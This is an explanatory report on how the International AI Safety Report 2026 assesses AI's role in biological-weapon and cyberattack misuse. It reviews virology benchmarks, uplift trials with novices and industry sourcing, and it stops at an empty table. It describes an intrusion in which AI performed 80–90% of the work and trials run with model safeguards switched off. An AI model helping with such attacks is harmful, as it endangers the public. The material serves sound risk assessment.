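# Biological and Cyber Misuse of AI in the International AI Safety Report 2026

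## The report and what it concluded

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of published research on the abilities of advanced AI, the risks they bring and ways to manage those risks. It began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the attending governments agreed to support a shared scientific assessment. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit on AI in India. It has about seven pages on each of two kinds of deliberate misuse, cyberattacks and the development of biological and chemical weapons.

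### Authorship, process and cut-off

More than 30 people wrote the report, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers under Bengio, and they had full discretion over its content. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior academic advisers, companies, civil-society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. According to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one representative to the panel. The panel gave technical feedback only, and the report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of those governments or of Bengio.

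The UK Government commissioned the report, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), and the secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that commented on the draft, though the writers were free to ignore the companies' comments. These four companies also supplied some of the evidence.

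The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses evidence published before December 2025, so its findings describe AI as it stood at the end of that year. It makes no policy recommendations.

### Emerging risks and the evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is about general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. It also includes some models trained on biological data, where scientists can adapt one model to a wide range of problems. It covers only "emerging risks", defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It focuses on these risks because scientists understand them least, so much of the uncertainty it reports comes from this choice of subject.

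AI abilities change within months, while evidence about their effects takes longer to gather. Governments that act early may impose ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". In biology, for example, experiments on whether AI helps people with laboratory tasks are rare and expensive, and the early ones soon went out of date as better models appeared. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released on 1 July 2026, makes the same argument and warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. Bengio co-wrote a message for its release, so the two reports are not fully independent.

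One partial solution is to decide in advance how to respond. Several AI developers have named capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing such plans. It is still difficult to establish whether a model has reached a threshold.

### The biological findings

General-purpose AI can give people detailed information relevant to developing biological and chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues mention instructions, help when a procedure goes wrong, and guidance on technical and regulatory obstacles. Much of the underlying information is already on the internet, but they say AI can help novices, meaning people without specialist training in the field, find the relevant material faster and can explain it for their specific task. They also report that models can supply some tacit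 knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by doing and seldom write down.

Models also match or exceed experts on many tests of relevant knowledge. These tests are mostly benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models. For example, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the experts on a test of virology troubleshooting. The report also charts the best AI score on several benchmarks over time as a percentage of the experts' score, and the leading models approach or pass 100% on a range of tests. However, the report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

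In 2025, several major developers released new models with extra safeguards because their testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help towards a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic both said that they had no definitive evidence that their models could do this, and that they added the safeguards as a precaution.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 expresses the most uncertainty about whether any of this raises the real risk of an attack. The natural measure is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with a baseline such as internet search alone. If half of one group succeeds with AI and a third of another succeeds with a search engine, the uplift is the difference between those two rates. Running that experiment on an actual weapon might break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers give volunteers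 harmless substitute tasks instead. Governments also classify much of what they know. Early published trials found little or no uplift, but a later one by Anthropic found substantial uplift on substitute tasks for one part of the process.

Some experts argue that novices still face serious obstacles in acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. Others argue that AI makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does. A person could hold both positions. The harder disagreement is over who gains. AI might mainly make trained people more efficient, or it might bring in people who could not have started without it, which would widen the pool of possible attackers far more. The same part of the report covers chemical weapons, for which there has been less testing.

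### The cyber findings

In its cyber section, the International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes that both criminals and hackers backed by states are already using AI in their attacks, and it considers the evidence for this strong. Much of this evidence comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which companies or agencies describe attacker activity they have observed. State-linked groups have used AI to analyse publicly known flaws and to write code for hacking tools. Underground markets sell ready-made AI tools, which lowers the skill a buyer needs.

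Among cyber tasks, AI is strongest at writing malicious code and finding software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to compromise a computer system. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. The International AI Safety Report 2026 attributes the skill at finding flaws to the large datasets available for training. It adds that performance in controlled settings gives only limited insight into real-world attacks, partly because most tests cover one isolated skill at a time.

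Nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack in the real world when the report was completed. The nearest case was an intrusion that Anthropic described in November 2025, in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at critical decisions. In its summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 makes the stronger claim that AI systems "cannot yet" execute attacks autonomously. The lack of reported attacks does not establish this, and the support for it comes from research in which AI systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were in an operation and failed to recover from simple errors. Those results apply to the models tested and go out of date as quickly as the results of the biological trials.

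AI's effect on the number and severity of cyberattacks is unknown. The International AI Safety Report 2026 compares recent trends with evidence of AI use to estimate how much of each trend AI explains. Microsoft recorded a 23% rise in attempts to steal login credentials, and the security firm Zscaler found that criminals using ten major families of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment, took 92.7% more data than before. The report judges that AI's contribution to this kind of theft was limited and probably secondary to other causes. It considers AI very likely to have contributed to phishing, in which attackers trick people with deceptive messages. Better detection could account for part of any recorded rise. The report concludes more firmly that AI had so far mostly sped up or enlarged existing kinds of attack and had seldom created new ones.

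It was also unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. Software that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the program's owner, who can then repair it. Such abilities are called dual use because they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Biology has the same problem. Knowledge that might help someone make a weapon also helps medical researchers, so a filter strict enough to block the weapon maker will also hinder the researchers. Open-weight models add a further difficulty because anyone can download their trained parameters, run the models privately and alter them. Developers cannot recall these models or monitor their use, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

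Bengio was blunter than the report in *Yoshua Bengio*, a Transformer interview from the day it was published. He said that AI's ability to aid hackers had grown far faster than the ability to detect and block such use. His claim is about policing the misuse of AI models. It does not settle whether attackers or defenders have the advantage overall, which the report left open.

### How firm the two sets of conclusions are

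The International AI Safety Report 2026 draws firmer conclusions about cyber misuse than about biological misuse. Its introduction lists cybersecurity vulnerabilities among the subjects that now have robust empirical evidence, and contrasts these with risks for which the evidence consists of modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. The report does not place biological weapons in either group by name, but the second description fits most of the evidence it cites on them. It cites documented cases of cyber misuse, with named companies describing particular operations, whereas its evidence on biology consists of tests, a few trials and the decisions of developers who were themselves unsure. It describes no case of anyone using AI to make a biological weapon.

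This difference in evidence does not show which danger is greater. Cyberattacks are common and many victims notice them, so evidence accumulates even if nobody sets out to collect it. Biological attacks are rare, though one could be very severe, and states keep much of what they know about attempts secret. The lack of a public biological case is therefore somewhat reassuring, but much less so than a lack of public cyber cases would be.

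The report's finding that attackers use AI in cyberattacks is well supported, but the report cannot establish how many attacks would have failed or never begun without AI. On that question, its evidence is not much stronger for cyber misuse than for biological misuse.

### What changed from the January 2025 edition

The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) covered evidence up to 5 December 2024, so the two editions are about a year apart. It reported that AI had shown ability in cybersecurity tasks of low and medium complexity, and that state-sponsored actors were "exploring" its use to survey targets. The 2026 edition reported that criminals and states were using AI in live operations, and described one intrusion that ran largely without human effort.

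The main news on biology in the first edition was OpenAI's own tests. Evaluators preferred the plans of its o1 model to those of experts with a PhD 72% of the time, and the company raised its assessment of biological risk from "low" to "medium". OpenAI had not tested whether the model was useful to novices. By the second edition, developers had added protections. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an interim update from November 2025, reported that three leading developers had done so (Bengio, Zeng and Zhu, 2025). Both editions describe the uncertainty about practical effect in much the same terms.

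The second edition also has a narrower scope. The first covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the second largely leaves to others, including the UN panel. An official of the US Department of Commerce sat on the advisory panel for the first edition, and the United States is the only country on the panel's 2025 list that is missing from the 2026 list.

### How much rests on industry sources

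Asterisks in the reference list mark "industry-affiliated" references. According to the note at the head of the list, these are papers published by a for-profit AI company or papers with more than half of their authors affiliated with one. In practice, asterisks also appear on reports from security firms such as CrowdStrike and Dragos.

The cyber section cites 92 different sources, of which 32 (35%) have an asterisk marking them as industry sources. In the biology section, 18 of 81 (22%) do. These shares understate how much the sections depend on industry, because the industry sources mostly support the most important claims. The table counts the references for each main claim.

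| Claim | Sources | With asterisk |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | | |
| AI can provide information relevant to weapons development | 7 | 5 |
| Leading models approach or pass experts on a range of benchmarks | 4 | 4 |
| One model outscored 94% of virology experts | 1 | 0 |
| Developers released models with extra safeguards | 5 | 5 |
| Practical barriers still hinder novices | 3 | 0 |
| **Cyber** | | |
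| Criminals and state-linked groups use AI | 5 | 5 |
| AI helps to find software vulnerabilities | 7 | 2 |
| One system found 77% of planted flaws | 2 | 0 |
| AI did 80–90% of the work in one intrusion | 1 | 1 |
| AI cannot reliably carry out long attacks | 4 | 1 |
| AI has mostly enlarged existing kinds of attack | 2 | 1 |

Five of these eleven claims rest wholly or mostly on industry sources. One of the five is the finding the writers are most confident in, that attackers already use AI.

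Some reliance on companies' own accounts is hard to avoid. Only the company that runs a model can see what its customers do with it, and a company is the obvious source for its own decision to add safeguards. The weaker claims are those outsiders can't check, such as which accounts belonged to a state-linked group or what share of an intrusion AI carried out. A developer's interests can also conflict, since it may want to play down what its model can do for an attacker but also want to be seen catching one.

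The asterisk is also an imperfect guide to industry sources. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites the Frontier Model Forum twice on biological testing and describes it as an AI industry consortium, but doesn't give it an asterisk. The virology result rightly has none because no AI company published it, whereas most of the other evidence that models rival biological experts came from the companies' own tests.

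## A virology test on which AI outscored most experts

OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical problems that arise in virology laboratories. SecureBio, which works on pandemic prevention, published the test in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Jasper Götting and colleagues wrote the accompanying paper. Bengio and colleagues use the result as their example of AI supplying tacit knowledge, so it matters whether the test measures more than recall of textbooks.

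### How the test works

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and on average they had almost six years. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 of them together submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and neither writer nor reviewer knew who the other was. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

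Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover virology methods that could be used in medicine or misused. SecureBio left out general laboratory methods, along with a small amount of virology it considered too hazardous.

In the multiple-choice version, four to ten statements follow each question, and the person or model must pick out every true statement and no false ones. There is no partial credit, so someone who finds only three of four true statements scores zero.

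This rule keeps scores low and widens the differences between them, so a modest difference in knowledge can double the score. Suppose every question had six statements and a person judged each one independently. Someone who judged 78% of the statements correctly would get roughly 22% of the questions right, while someone who judged 87% correctly would get roughly 43%.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 virologists provided the human scores. SecureBio gave each virologist questions from the areas of expertise they had listed. No one was given questions they had written or reviewed, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary on the results. The virologists could use the internet. They averaged 22.1% on their questions, and o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test.

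### What "outperformed 94%" means

The 94% figure is the share of experts whom o3 outscored when SecureBio compared it with each expert on the questions that expert had answered. This corresponds to 34 of the 36 experts. A difference of one expert would change the figure by almost three percentage points, so it hardly matters that AI Frontiers puts o3 at the 95th percentile.

A model's rank can differ from what its overall score would suggest. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the whole test but outranked only 75% of the experts, even though OpenAI gives 30.8% as the score of an expert at the 78th percentile. This is probably because some experts' fields had easier questions than others. The ranking allows for this by comparing each expert and the model on the same questions.

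The comparison also depends on the answer keys, which record what a few virologists agreed was right. Individual experts often failed to match the keys, and did worse than SecureBio had expected. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training data contain the views of many specialists, so their answers approximate "the wisdom of the crowd". If so, o3 was better than the 34 virologists at predicting what a group of virologists would agree on, but did not understand virology better. The difference may not matter much to someone who needs advice, since a consensus of specialists is usually good advice. But some keys may be wrong, and SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models' answers consistently differed from the key.

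SecureBio removed questions that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. The result therefore shows that AI can answer hard questions on which a search engine helps little. Because a search would answer many of the other questions a person might have, the test can't show how much AI adds beyond web search overall.

### Scores since 2025

Later models have done better, and some now outrank every expert who took the test.

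| Model | Date of result | Score | Experts outscored | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2025 | 33.6% | 75% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2025 | 37.6% | 81% | SecureBio |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | 100% | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 55.8% | not reported | OpenAI |

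Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore all the experts. GPT-5.5 was the second, SecureBio found in pre-release testing. GPT-5.6 Sol also outscored them all, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. A rank cannot rise above 100%, so only the raw score can now distinguish the leading models. It has risen by 12 points since o3.

Safety training makes the newest scores harder to interpret, because a model gets no credit for questions it refuses to answer. OpenAI therefore also calculates an upper bound that counts every refusal as a correct answer. GPT-6 Astra's upper bound is 63.1%.

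Open-weight models have reached similar levels. In July 2026, SecureBio issued a revised version of the test with 279 questions, 107 of which have no image. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on those 107 questions for 13 open-weight models, including the company's own. GLM-5.2 scored highest, with 56.4%, and Reflection AI's Beam scored 52%, both more than twice the experts' 21.1%. These figures are not strictly comparable with scores on the full test, which includes images.

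### Other biology benchmarks

SecureBio has built three further knowledge tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers everyday laboratory methods. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. World-Class Biology covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. It requires written answers, and graders mark them against a list of points that an answer must contain or avoid.

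| Test | Questions | Expert reference score | OpenAI model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology | 200 | 33% | 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Human Pathogen | 100 | 31% | 64.7% (GPT-5.5) | 61% (Beam) |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

The OpenAI scores come from SecureBio and the open-weight scores from Reflection AI, which ran the tests itself, so small differences between the two columns mean little. SecureBio sets each expert reference score a little above that of the median or average expert, which slightly favors the humans. Even the weakest of the 13 open-weight models scored 48.3% on the pathogen test.

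The International AI Safety Report's chart of biological benchmarks shows the same pattern on tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ran. The chart sets the experts' score at 100%. On that scale, o3's virology result would be about 198%, even though o3 got more than half the questions wrong.

Lennart Justen's *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (2025) supports the chart with data from outside the companies. Justen also co-wrote the paper on the virology test, so the study is not independent of SecureBio's work. Ho and Berg combined Justen's data with published company results in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025). Models mostly scored below the experts in early 2023, but by mid-2025 they scored clearly above them on most of the benchmarks and close to full marks on many.

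Ho and Berg consider the virology test much more informative than two other benchmarks, because its questions come from problems that virologists met in practice. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark tests hazardous knowledge with questions much like those in a science quiz. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on it, against 60% for experts. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can fix errors that were inserted into published laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble real ones, and point out that a person could look up the correct procedure.

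ProtocolQA is also the clearest exception to the pattern. On the multiple-choice version, o3 scored 78% and experts averaged 79%. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require short written answers and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs. The scientist at the 80th percentile scored 54%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than o3, scored 41.4%, or 45.4% if refusals count as correct. Astra may well have beaten the average scientist, since the 80th percentile is a high bar. The result is still a reason for caution about multiple-choice scores, because someone in a laboratory has no list of answers to choose from. However, models also beat experts on World-Class Biology, where they had no options to choose from.

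### Tacit knowledge

The main objection to treating these scores as evidence of danger is that weapons work depends on skills that a written test does not measure. Bengio and colleagues cite two works from 2014, among others, for the view that practical barriers still hold novices back. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues from the history of weapons programmes that access to materials and written instructions was often not enough, because the necessary skill stayed with particular people and teams. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson examine the same kind of skill in *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime*. If such skill is necessary, someone using a model that answers every test question correctly could still fail in the laboratory.

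One reply is that "tacit knowledge" covers at least two things. Some of it is physical, such as the feel of handling an instrument, which people acquire by practice. Ho and Berg call this somatic tacit knowledge and accept that multiple-choice tests generally do not measure it. They add that virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses do not seem to regard the lack of it as a much more important obstacle than others.

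The rest is knowledge that people could put into words but mostly pass on in conversation. For example, a researcher whose experiment has failed shows colleagues a picture of it, and one of them has seen the problem before. SecureBio designed the virology test to imitate this kind of exchange, and suggests that models have pieced together such advice from papers, online forums and patents. If so, some knowledge that experts considered tacit was already in writing, but too scattered for one person to find.

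Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey go further in *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They argue that safety assessments wrongly assume that weapons development requires tacit knowledge, when text can convey much of what a person needs. Sophie Rose and colleagues take a milder position in *The Near-Term Impact of AI on Biological Misuse* (2024), which Bengio and colleagues cite for the view that AI makes weapons development somewhat easier. Rose and colleagues wrote before the virology test came out, so they could not have drawn on its results. The 2014 works predate chatbots by years and could not address whether software might pass on some of this skill.

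Novices may also not know what to ask. Each question in the virology test clearly describes an experiment and was written by a virologist who knew which details mattered. A novice may not notice that something has gone wrong, or may leave out the detail that explains it. SecureBio accepts part of this objection, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can bring a beginner to the point where expert help becomes necessary, and that the test covers the problems on which people are most likely to fail without that help. This is plausible, but the test cannot confirm it because it included no novices. The test also measures only a single answer to each question, and Cai acknowledges this limit on SecureBio's behalf in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. A longer conversation might help novices, since the model could prompt them for the missing detail, but it might also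 give the model more chances to mislead them.

### How far the test settles the dispute

The test does refute one version of the tacit-knowledge argument, which holds that AI knows only what is in textbooks and cannot do practical troubleshooting. Models now answer troubleshooting questions better than virologists working in their own fields, and the gap is too large for the small number of experts or a few faulty answer keys to explain.

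The test is much weaker evidence that a novice with AI could make a weapon. AI Frontiers argues that publicly available models raise biological risk "by orders of magnitude" because they extend the skills of a few hundred top virologists to hundreds of millions of people. This treats good advice as equivalent to skill. Far more people can ask a model a question than could carry out the answer, and the test doesn't measure the size of either group.

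Ho and Berg conclude, more cautiously, that a low score would have been good evidence that a model added little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. They think the virology result makes it more credible that AI could help amateurs, but they remain sceptical of inferring this from multiple-choice tests. A developer can therefore reasonably take precautions after a high score without believing that the danger is proven.

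The test's makers are similarly cautious. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who lead SecureBio and its AI team, write in *2025 in Review* that it "remains an open question" how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk. SecureBio licenses its tests to AI developers, so its leaders have good reason to emphasise what the scores can show.

In 2025, SecureBio asked some of the virologists who took part in the project whether a model this good would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none were using one in their work, an early sign of the gap between test scores and practice. Their habits may have changed since. Still, higher scores alone would not show whether AI helps people get more done in the laboratory. Finding that out requires trials in which people attempt the work with and without AI.

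## Trials of whether AI helps novices

Researchers call such a trial an uplift study. They randomly assign volunteers to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempt the same task, and judges score the results, ideally without knowing who had AI. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in talent, motivation and background, so AI is the main remaining explanation for any difference beyond chance. Without the internet-only group, researchers might credit a model with information volunteers would have found through a search engine.

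### Substitute tasks and secrecy

A trial with a real weapon could break the law, so researchers use proxy tasks, which are harmless or partial versions of the dangerous task. In some trials, volunteers write a plan, which experts mark for plausibility but nobody carries out. In others, volunteers answer questions with known answers. In a few, they work in a laboratory with safe materials. Laboratory trials come closest to the real work, but the organisers provide equipment and supplies that an attacker would have to obtain in secret.

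A paper that showed exactly where AI helps would also show an attacker where to use it. Specialists call such findings information hazards, and concern about them affects which results become public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced a large laboratory trial that the Forum was funding with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. A review by a board of biosafety and national security experts would determine whether and when the results were published. This review is prudent, but the board would have most reason to withhold a finding of large uplift, so the published record may lean towards small effects.

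### Reading an uplift ratio

In an invented example, 4 of 20 people (20%) succeed with the internet alone, and 8 of another 20 (40%) succeed with AI. The uplift is 20 percentage points as a difference, or 2.0 as a ratio (40 ÷ 20). Ratios look impressive when hardly anyone succeeds without AI. For example, a rise from 1% to 4% is a ratio of 4, though 96% of people still fail.

In groups this small, chance could easily produce a doubling. Even if AI made no difference, a gap at least this wide would appear in about 30% of such trials. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only when that figure is below 5%, so they would report "no significant difference" here.

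Even with that result, AI could have had an effect. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios compatible with the data, runs from about 0.7 to 5.6. AI might have made people somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than five times as likely. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 1.4 and 2.8, which excludes a ratio of 1, meaning no effect. The number of successes matters as much as the number of volunteers, because a large trial in which almost everyone fails also produces a wide interval.

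### Two early studies

Two studies from early 2024 found little or no benefit from AI. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND, a US research organisation, in which fifteen teams of three played attackers and planned a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots from summer 2023. Experts then judged how viable each plan was.

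The plans had serious flaws with or without AI, and the scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.64; if AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about two times in three). Teams with one chatbot scored slightly below the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly above them. With so few teams, the exercise could have detected only a very large effect. Mouton and colleagues also acknowledged that the results were sensitive to who was in each team. The chatbots were public versions that refused some requests, so the exercise tested their safeguards as well as their knowledge.

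OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), by Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues, avoided refusals by using a research version of GPT-4. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students with some biology training answered written questions about creating a biological threat, half with GPT-4 and half without. On a ten-point scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than those without it. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

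Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that policymakers should treat both studies as guides to designing better studies. That was fair at the time, but the models tested are now so old that the results are mainly of historical interest.

### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

Bengio and colleagues base their statement that AI gave "substantial assistance" on a trial in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. Novices worked on proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without the relevant safeguards. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, list the uplift ratios as 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same release. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological,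 radiological and nuclear.)

A ratio of 2.53 implies a low baseline. Nobody can score more than full marks, so the internet-only group must have averaged less than 40%. The trial was also small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier uplift studies as extremely small and gives 8 to 10 participants as an example. In groups of that size, one or two unusually able people can shift the average considerably.

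The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls this a "real-world" uplift study, which is accurate only in that real people did the work, since nobody acquired anything. After an earlier trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported that novices did somewhat better with AI, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. A higher score can therefore mean a less flawed plan that still would not work. Still, the result for Claude Opus 4 contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model with stronger safeguards.

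### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The results of the trial backed by the Frontier Model Forum appeared on 18 February 2026, two weeks after the International AI Safety Report 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The trial is the largest and longest of its kind.

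The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in relevant laboratory work. For eight weeks they attended four-hour sessions, five days a week. They used safe materials to attempt five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training, a four-hour introduction to AI and a goal for each task, but no scientific instruction. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet. This group could choose among the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

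Hong and colleagues chose completion of three core tasks as the main outcome in advance. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because almost everyone failed. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Given the internet-only group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

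Other measures mostly favoured the AI group. In a task that involved growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). The p-value comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in AI's favour, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner.

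Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed 21 of them. These 21 results largely repeat one another, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so they are less conclusive than 21 independent results would be.

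Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does. Those with access to AI thought it less useful by the eighth week than in the second, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier users of AI were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

A much smaller pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology. It found no significant benefit from AI on a routine task with bacteria, but with only ten participants it was very unlikely to find one.

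### Poor hands or poor advice

The result may have been weak because novices lack tacit knowledge, which the virology test in the previous section could not measure. If so, better models might not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with AI, and they offer another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND.

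They concentrated on a task that began with choosing, entirely at the computer, which of the supplied materials to combine and how. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as choosing correctly. But many had requested several candidates that included the right ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 used a workable combination and method in their final attempt. Twelve people completed the task, so counting only those 29 as having chosen correctly raises the AI group's success rate at the hands-on part from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29).

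Rodriguez and colleagues trace many of the wrong choices to wrong advice from the models. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly worded questions. The 29 people who chose well may also have been the most capable, and the others might have failed at the lab work even if they had chosen well. Still, the analysis undermines the idea that poor manual skill explains the whole result. It also gives a specific reason to expect more uplift from newer models, though only another trial with novices could confirm this.

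The trial's organisers had expected growing cells to be difficult without a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from their own laboratory experience that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The result on growing cells fits their argument, but it is not evidence of uplift, because if novices can learn a skill from the internet alone, the danger already existed without AI. The very low completion rate for the three core tasks suggests that inexperience still stops most people from finishing a longer project.

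### Trials without a laboratory

Novices gain far more from AI when all the work takes place on a computer. Zhang and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve with either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

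This is the clearest positive result in the field, but it partly follows from earlier benchmark results. The problems included the Virology Capabilities Test and similar tests on which models working alone outscore experts, so a novice who copied the model's answers would do well. The novices often scored lower than the models did alone, which means they didn't get the full benefit of the models' help. All the answers on the written and multiple-choice tests came from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI.

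Writing a plan falls somewhere between answering questions and working in a laboratory, and trials of it have had conflicting results. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a trial with 527 non-experts, about 140 of whom wrote plans for a biological attack. These participants had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had no degree in the subject. One group used a pre-release AI model from the start, a second had only the internet, and a third wrote a plan with the internet and then revised it with AI. Experts marked the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

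Gupta and colleagues found no "material uplift" in biology. They did find it for radiological weapons, but report that it fell below their threshold after changes to the model. A modest benefit could fail their test, because AI had to improve some measure by at least a tenth of its scale, with statistical significance, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. The experts rated the AI's instruction as at least as good as an expert's in 19% of the biological plans, but this did not make the plans clearly better overall.

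Reflection AI also tested whether its Beam model helped novices plan, but compared it with another open-weight model, Kimi K3, rather than with internet access. The company wanted to know what releasing Beam would add to the models people could already download. The trial covered only one pathogen and was too small to give a statistically significant result. A null result in such a comparison could mean that neither model helps or that both help equally.

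### Whether the evidence is still "mixed"

The table gives the main result of each trial that compared AI with the internet alone.

| Trial | Participants | AI models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
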